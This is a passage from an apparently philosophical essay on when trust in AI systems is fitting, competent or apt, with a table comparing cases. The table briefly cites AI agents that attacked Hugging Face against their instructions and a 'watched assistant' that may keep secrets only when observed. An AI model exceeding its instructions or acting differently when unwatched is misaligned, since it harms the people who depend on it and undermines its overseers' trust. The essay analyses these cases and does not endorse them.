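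Trust can also be fitting when the trusted party fails, because trustworthiness, like a rate of 98%, allows for some failures. One of the considerate assistant's two mistakes was to tell a colleague that the woman would be out every Thursday morning. It had no way of knowing that the colleague's mother attended the same Thursday clinic. The woman's trust was fitting because the assistant was competent and was trying to protect her. Although she was disappointed, she has no reason to feel betrayed, and her trust in the assistant may be just as fitting the next day.

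Carter also asks how well the truster did. Suppose a foolish man trusts the one honest person in a village of tricksters, and she does what he trusted her to do. His trust succeeds, but only by luck. Trust is competent if it comes from a disposition to trust successfully often enough, and it is "apt" if it succeeds because of that competence. Someone might object that nothing has gone wrong, since the woman did what she was trusted to do because she is honest. Carter answers that she deserves full credit, but the man doesn't.

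If the owner of the considerate assistant had chosen it by tossing a coin, her trust would be fitting and usually successful but not competent. Her trust might also be competent if she had chosen the assistant after reading careful, independent tests. Like competence, warrant depends on how the trust came about, but competence is a general skill that she could also use to judge the next assistant.

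A person can be competent without being infallible. As Carter explains in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, a baseball player can be a competent hitter while hitting the ball safely only about 30% of the time. We also don't test people's competence when they are drugged or when somebody has tricked them into trusting. A company might train an AI assistant to seem considerate, and a user who was fooled wouldn't thereby show that she was bad at deciding whom to trust, although her trust would be unfitting.

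The same paper describes Inspector Pazzi, who is trying to catch an art thief and asks a museum curator, Dr. Fell, to help. Pazzi knows that Fell has always been trustworthy. But the thief is Fell's lover, and Fell tosses a coin to decide whether to betray Pazzi. The coin lands in Pazzi's favour, so Fell helps him. In this paper, Carter says Pazzi's trust is competent and successful, but doesn't succeed because of his competence. By the stricter standard of *Trust and Trustworthiness*, it doesn't seem to succeed at all, since Fell helped because of the coin toss and not because he was trustworthy.

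Carter developed this account for trust between people and leaves open what trustworthiness requires, so the account can't settle whether an AI system merits trust. But it does show that trust can go wrong in ways that comparing confidence with success rates would miss. It also gives a reason to doubt that fittingness is the only other standard we need, since the coin-tosser's trust in the considerate assistant is fitting even though tossing a coin is a poor way to choose an assistant.

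### The cases compared

The table applies these distinctions to the earlier cases and the two assistants.

| Case | Attitude | Property that would merit it | Does calibration detect it? | What the main accounts imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims program | Trust that its advice is right | Being right often enough on claims of that kind | Yes, if the clerk can tell easy claims from hard ones | Gambetta, if his definition covers machines: trust fits when the estimate is accurate. Jones: this is only reliance |
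| Retinal program | A patient's trust in it with her sight | Competence and responsiveness to her dependence | Only the competence | Hatherley and Jones: unfitting. Simion and Kelp: fitting for detecting retinopathy, which is its function |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Trust to clean the floor | A disposition to do what it is for | Mostly, once we know what it is for | Simion and Kelp: fitting. Baier, Hawley and Jones: this is only reliance |
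| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | Trust to stay within their instructions | Treating people's dependence as a reason to do so | No; most agents never joined the attack | Jones: unfitting. Simion and Kelp: it depends on what training selected the agents to do |
| Companion chatbot | Trust with a readiness to feel betrayed | Being answerable to the user | No | Holton's account with Strawson's: unfitting toward the chatbot, though resentment of the company may fit |
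| AlphaGo | Admiration | For the move, excellence; for the player, excellence that comes from commitment | Its wins are evidence of skill but not of commitment | Kauppinen: only the move merits it. Keller's account: AlphaGo might merit it as a Go player |
| AI under the European guidelines | The public's trust | Trustworthiness in the system, or in the people and institutions behind it | Only how well the system performs | Metzinger: only people can merit it. Purves and colleagues: an institution's system, including its staff, can |
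| Watched assistant | Trust to keep a secret | Treating the user's dependence as a reason | Not from the record; estimates for unwatched situations would help | Jones: unfitting. Carter: reliance succeeds, but trust misses its mark |
| Considerate assistant | Trust to keep a secret | The same | Not from the record, which looks like the watched assistant's | Jones: fitting. Carter: trust succeeds when the assistant's trustworthiness explains why it kept the secret |
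| Considerate assistant that slips by mistake | Trust to keep a secret | The same | No; one failure hardly changes the success rate | Jones: fitting but disappointed. Carter: unsuccessful, though competent if she chose the assistant well |
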